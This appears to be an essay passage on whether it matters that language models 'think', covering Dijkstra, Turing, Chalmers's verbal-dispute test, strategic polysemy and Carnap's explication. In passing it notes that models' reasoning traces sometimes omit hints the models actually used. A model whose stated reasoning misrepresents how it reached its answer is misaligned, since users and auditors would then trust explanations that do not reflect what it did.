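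The new results are much weaker evidence about how the models work. Systems that solve open problems may make many attempts, run programs and use software to check their proofs, so a success doesn't show that the network could have done it alone. Koplow and colleagues' findings about long calculations without tools still stand. A correct proof also doesn't reveal how its author found it. A computer has checked the proof of OpenAI's November 2026 result on the Fourier transform line by line, as Andreas Maier reported in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. The proof would have passed even if every word of the model's reasoning trace had been misleading, and passing doesn't show whether the model met Boghossian's condition of drawing each conclusion because it took the premises to support it.

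## Whether the word "thinking" matters if the capabilities are the same

A mathematician can use a correct proof without knowing whether its author thinks. Some people conclude that it hardly matters whether language models think, because neither answer would add to what we know about the models' abilities. They differ from deflationists, who answer that the models don't think.

### Submarines, usage and "schmought"

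The best-known remark of this kind comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who told a conference in Texas that the question whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim" (*The threats to computing science*, 1984). People often misquote this as "no more interesting than", as the web page *quote of the day* does. Dijkstra made the remark in passing, while complaining that the founders of computing had left the field confused about its own subject, so he probably meant that the question was irrelevant to computer scientists' work. He still thought words could do harm, since he went on to criticise a company for advertising "Thought Processors".

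Everyone agrees about how submarines move. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. Russian has a single verb for both swimming and sailing, but knowing this doesn't help anyone understand submarines. The comparison would fit language models if people disagreed only about whether to call what the models do "thinking", but many of the disputes are about how models work or what they can do.

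Turing also dismissed the original question as "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Rapaport treats these as two separate changes and gives the word "computer" as an example of a change in usage. In 1936, Turing used it to mean a person who calculates, but by 1950 he was distinguishing human computers from digital ones. If the meaning of "think" widened in the same way, the sentence "machines think" would become true without anyone discovering anything new about machines. If opinion changed instead, people would keep the old meaning and come to believe that machines fit it.

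Surveys suggest that many people now use words like "thinking" for AI, though it is less clear what they mean by them. In January 2025, a survey by Elon University found that about half of American adults used language models. Among these users, 39 per cent said their main model showed a capacity to think and reason at least some of the time, and 49 per cent thought it was smarter than they were. These figures appear in *Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are*, whose title overstates the second result, which covers only users. In a July 2026 poll of 1,110 Americans by YouGov (2026), 33 per cent said AI was better than people at questions requiring complex reasoning, and 28 per cent said it was worse. But people can rate a machine's answers highly without believing that it reasons, as most do with a calculator.

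Journalists seem to be more cautious. News From The States reports that Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University studied news writing and were surprised to find that it didn't typically describe AI in human terms. Even verbs such as "learns" didn't always imply, in context, that the technology was like a person.

Answers to surveys are also hard to interpret. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people who ascribe mental states to a chatbot may believe what they say or may only be endorsing a form of words. The answers also depend on how the models are described. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) asked people about 40 mental capacities and found that presenting the models as companions changed which ones people ascribed to them. So Turing's forecast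 has come only partly true, because someone who says that a model is thinking will be understood but should still expect disagreement.

Chalmers made a third remark that people could use to dismiss the question. In his 2023 lecture, he defended the possibility of an AI system that thinks without senses. An opponent might define thought as the human kind, which involves the senses, and say that such a system would have only "schmought". Chalmers doubted that the word "thought" works this way, and added that "AI schmought seems good enough". In the published version, he calls the activity "schminking" and says that AI systems that do it would be "on a par with humans who think".

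This doesn't show that language models are good enough. A system schminks only if it meets every condition that belongs to our concept of thinking, and lacks at most some hidden ingredient that scientists have found in human thought. Whether the models meet those conditions is part of the dispute. The remark also doesn't specify what schmought is good enough for. It might be good enough for proving theorems, but if the missing ingredient were a capacity to feel pain, its absence would greatly affect how we should treat the system.

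### Banning the word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, describes a way to find out whether people disagree only about a word. He starts with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. The man passes from the north of the squirrel to the east, south and west, but he never gets behind it, because it always faces him. People who agree on all this can still argue about whether he goes round the squirrel, because they mean different things by "go round". A dispute is verbal if it arises wholly from such a disagreement about meaning.

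To test whether a dispute is only about a word, we ban the word and its synonyms and ask the parties to state some part of their disagreement without them. If they can, and what they state isn't just another dispute about a word, they disagree about more than language. For example, two people who argue about whether a man is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he stabbed anyone, while two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else they can think of.

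One side in a verbal dispute can still be wrong. If both intend to use "go round" as other English speakers do, one may be mistaken about what those speakers mean. That would be a mistake about English, and a good dictionary could correct it without further observation of the squirrel.

Suppose Ruth and Omar have read the same 500 answers from a language model and agree about which are correct. Ruth says the model thinks, and Omar says it doesn't. We then ask each of them to explain what they meant without using "think", "reason", "understand" or any substitute.

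Perhaps Ruth meant that the model will also solve problems unlike any in its training, and Omar meant that it will fail at them. If so, they agree about its outputs so far but disagree about future ones. They could settle this by testing the model on such problems, as researchers have done with enlarged and altered puzzles.

Or they may expect the same behaviour in every situation and disagree about what produces it. Nobody could test a language model in every situation, but multiplying two-digit numbers is a task small enough to test completely. There are 90 such numbers, so there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 possible questions. One machine stores all 8,100 answers. Another stores only the products of single digits and does long multiplication. The two machines give the same answers, but damage would affect them differently. If an engineer changes the stored answer to 23 × 47 in the first machine,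 only that answer goes wrong. If she changes both 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 from 56 to 54 in the second, 644 answers go wrong, because every multiplication with a 7 in one number and an 8 in the other uses that product. If Ruth thinks that a model is like the second machine and Omar thinks that it is like the first, they disagree about how the model works, not about the meaning of a word.

Two people might agree about every calculation inside a language model and still disagree about whether it has any experience while it works. No experiment could settle this at present, but that doesn't make it a dispute about words. Chalmers gives the example of whether the number of odd digits in the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi is odd or even. Nobody will ever count them, and arguing about it would be pointless, but the answer doesn't depend on what any word means.

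Finally, suppose Ruth and Omar agree about the model's future behaviour, its inner workings and its lack of conscious experience. Ruth says it thinks because it works out answers by general methods. Omar says it doesn't, because he reserves the word for conscious beings. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label. We can call working out answers by general methods thinking₁, and doing so consciously thinking₂. Ruth and Omar both accept that the model does thinking₁ and doesn't do thinking₂. They disagree only about which of the two to call "thinking", so this version of their dispute, unlike the others, is purely verbal.

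Chalmers stresses that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and real between another. The disagreement over whether reasoning must involve a search was largely about a definition. The claim that language models only associate is about how one internal state leads to the next, and people would still disagree about it if nobody used the word "think". Many disputes are partly verbal, because the parties mean different things by the word and also disagree about the facts. People can also agree only verbally, as when Ruth and her brother both say that the model thinks, but she means that it solves new problems and he means that it is conscious.

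The test can fail if the banned word expresses an idea that no other words can. If "good" were a language's only moral word, people who couldn't use it would be unable to say what they disagreed about, even though their disagreement was real. "Thinking" seems unlikely to be such a word, because philosophers have stated the proposed requirements for thought, such as responding correctly to evidence or having goals, without using it. "Conscious" is a better candidate, since people who try to explain it usually fall back on phrases such as "what it is like", which mean much the same.

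### When the label has consequences

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, explains that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response would be to declare it over. But people sometimes need an answer about a word even when they agree about everything else. Chalmers points out that what counts as marriage or murder may in some sense be a verbal question, yet the answer can change someone's life. The same can happen with a contract. Suppose an insurance company promises to give every claim careful thought, then has a language model decide the claims. The company and a customer might agree about what the model did, but a court would still have to decide whether it was careful thought, and somebody's money would depend on the answer. The court would probably ask what the customer could reasonably have expected when she signed, which is a different question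 from what philosophers should mean by "thought".

The word can also affect how far people trust a model's explanations. If a product labels a reasoning trace "thinking", users may assume that the trace shows how the model reached its answer, but models sometimes use hints that their traces don't mention. Shanahan explains that we can trust a theorem-proving program because each sentence it writes comes from a process whose steps mirror the steps of the logic. To trust a language model's arguments in the same way, we would have to look inside the model and find a similar mechanism. Whether we call the model a thinker doesn't affect whether it has one. We can also trust a particular proof without trusting its author if a computer has checked it.

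Labels can also affect whom people blame. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that when people describe systems as agents rather than tools, they more easily treat failures as natural events and lose sight of who is accountable. This is a real risk, but it comes from a bad inference as much as from the word, since the people behind a system can be responsible for what it does whether or not it thinks.

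The word "thinking" could mislead people about a model's moral standing, because someone who hears "it thinks" may conclude that it can suffer. People don't always draw this conclusion. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when people ascribe minds to things, their judgements fall along two separable dimensions, one for felt experience and one for abilities such as reasoning and planning. A person can therefore rate a model highly for reasoning without supposing that it feels anything.

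### Words with two senses

LaCroix and colleagues mainly discuss words that have both a familiar, rich sense and a narrow technical one. Most such ambiguity is innocent. They call it "strategic polysemy" when a speaker gains from both senses at once. One form, which they call "glosslighting", is using a technical term to suggest its familiar meaning while remaining able to deny having meant it. A company might advertise that its model thinks before it answers and, when challenged, explain that "thinking" is just its name for a mode that produces longer text.

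LaCroix and colleagues' example from research is the 2022 paper by Jason Wei's team that made "chain of thought" popular. The paper leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning, but its title says the method "Elicits Reasoning". Developers later built such words into their products, and one model has a setting called "enable_Thinking" that makes it write longer responses. Another example is the word "agent". Google describes AI agents as systems that "show reasoning, planning, and memory". LaCroix and colleagues answer that such a system is simply a loop that generates text, calls tools, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

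That answer repeats the redescription fallacy, because describing the loop doesn't show that the system inside it can't plan. LaCroix and colleagues assume that words like "reason" suggest abilities the models lack. Where that is true, the words mislead. But if a model does work out its answers by general methods, it is accurate to say that it reasons in that sense. So we can't always tell whether a term is misleading without first finding out what the system does.

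They also say that polysemy can be strategic even if nobody intends to deceive, as long as the misleading effect is foreseeable. This avoids guesswork about motives, but makes it important to show that people are misled. In physics, someone who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it, but this technical sense of "work" rarely deceives anybody. Terms for AI are more likely to mislead, because many customers can't check what the product does and the seller profits if they overestimate it. Even so, the charge of strategic polysemy is strongest when a speaker uses the rich sense to attract people and the narrow one to answer critics. That is unfair whether or not the models think, and the way to expose it is to ask which sense the speaker means and what evidence there is for it.

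In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed a remedy similar to Chalmers's test. Programmers liked to give parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. McDermott suggested calling such a part G0034 and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding. If people were convinced only when it was called UNDERSTAND, their belief rested on the name.

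Researchers can mislead themselves in this way as well as the public. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that terms borrowed from human life were common and becoming more so. They accept that the assumptions behind these terms are often useful. But someone who pictures a model's computation as human thought may assume that the model has to reason in ordinary language, or that a test designed for people is right for it, and so overlook designs and tests that would work better.

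### Shanahan's advice

Shanahan accepts words like "thinks" as useful shorthand for processes whose details don't interest us. Saying that a phone thinks its owner is in the car park does no harm, because nobody takes it literally. With language models, it is easier to forget that such words are shorthand, because the models behave so much like people. Shanahan therefore recommends that people who use these words keep reminding themselves how the systems work.

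In one of Shanahan's examples, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks a simple chatbot the same question. Both answer "Burundi". Alice may casually say that both knew. But Bob knew that Alice was asking, wanted to tell her something and could have checked a map if she had doubted him. The simple chatbot could do none of this, so its correct answer gives Alice less reason than Bob's does to expect the other things that usually go with knowing.

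In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies that this was an argument that language models can't have beliefs, as many readers thought, and regrets some of the wording that encouraged that reading. Saying that models don't literally have beliefs is Shanahan's shorthand for saying that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for a model where it would be for a person. The word was originally used in situations where someone finds something out and then acts differently. If you ask a friend whether a pot is full of water, she can go and look, but a chatbot limited to text can't. Shanahan says that the need for caution lessens as developers add images, web searches, the ability to run programs and finally a body.

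Many systems now have several of these abilities. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and revises its diagnosis of the fault is much closer to the friend who looks in the pot than the chatbots of 2022. By Shanahan's own standard, saying that such an agent believes the fault is in line 40 needs fewer caveats. This doesn't make every mental word equally safe. Shanahan treated reasoning separately from belief, because a logical inference is valid whatever it is about. So a lack of contact with the world was never a good reason to deny that a chatbot could reason.

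Another suggestion that goes back to Shanahan is to describe a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can say it is playing a worried friend without saying that it is worried. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this as a way to separate human-like language from the claim that somebody is having an experience, and adds that it doesn't rule out artificial minds. The idea works well for feelings but less well for problem-solving. An actor who plays a mathematician needn't know any mathematics, but if he writes a new and correct proof during the play, somebody must have worked it out.

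### The same harm under any name

A model that recommends the wrong dose of a drug can kill a patient whether or not it thinks, just as a submarine can sink a ship whether or not it swims. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help a thief or the bank, again whether or not it thinks. Rapaport similarly argues that whether a model passes the Turing test is irrelevant to the social and moral problems that arise when people take its output at face value.

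That is right about the label, but anyone who wants to predict harm still needs to know the facts that people often use it to express. If a model gave the right doses in 500 past cases, a hospital has to know whether it will also do so for a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses. Ruth and Omar disagreed about this kind of fact when they discussed how the model would handle unfamiliar problems. The hospital can test the model without deciding whether to call what it does thinking, but it can't safely ignore their disagreement just because they used the word "thinking".

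The label can also cause harm through its effect on people. The workshop *Proceedings* warn that people who see mental states in AI systems may come to rely too much on the systems' advice and emotional support. Conversely, someone who is sure that a machine can't think may assume that it can't get around a security barrier, and so leave the barrier weak.

### Choosing a definition for its usefulness

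If ordinary usage doesn't settle whether models think, we could choose a definition for what it helps us do. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. As LaCroix and colleagues summarise it, the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple, and whoever proposes it should say which everyday sense it is meant to capture. People have classified whales, for example, in different ways for different purposes. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that a whale is a fish, although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. Chalmers uses the passage to show that Ishmael may disagree with the biologist Linnaeus only about the word. Still, biologists had a good reason to prefer their classification. If we know only that an animal is a mammal, we can predict that the mother feeds her young on milk, whereas we learn mainly from Ishmael's classification that the animal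 lives in water and is shaped like a fish.

A good definition of thinking should support predictions, but different people need different predictions. An engineer who wants to know whether a model will cope with new problems could define thinking as the use of general methods. An auditor deciding whether to accept a model's explanations would do better with a definition that requires the stated steps to produce the answer. A model could meet the engineer's definition and fail the auditor's, so a report that the model thinks, without saying which definition it used, could lead the auditor to accept explanations that nobody had checked.

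Usefulness also depends on who is choosing the definition. A company may find a broad definition of thinking useful when it advertises a model and a strict one useful when a customer sues. Carnap's conditions give some protection against self-serving definitions, because they require similarity to the ordinary concept, and a definition that counts thermostats as thinking isn't very similar to it. Choosing a definition before seeing which systems meet it also helps.

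Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. If someone asks whether language models think, and a researcher replies that they meet a new definition of thinking, the researcher seems to have answered a different question. The objection also applies to Turing, who replaced the question whether machines can think with one about a game, though he said openly that he was doing so. It is more serious when someone proves a result about the new concept and then states it using the old word without acknowledging the change in meaning. LaCroix and colleagues see the same fault in glosslighting, which exploits both meanings at once.

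Whether the change of subject matters depends on what the person wanted to know. If she asked whether a model thinks because she was afraid of hurting it, its score on unfamiliar puzzles doesn't answer her question, whatever definition the researcher prefers. If she wanted to know whether it could help with an unsolved problem, the score is a large part of the answer.
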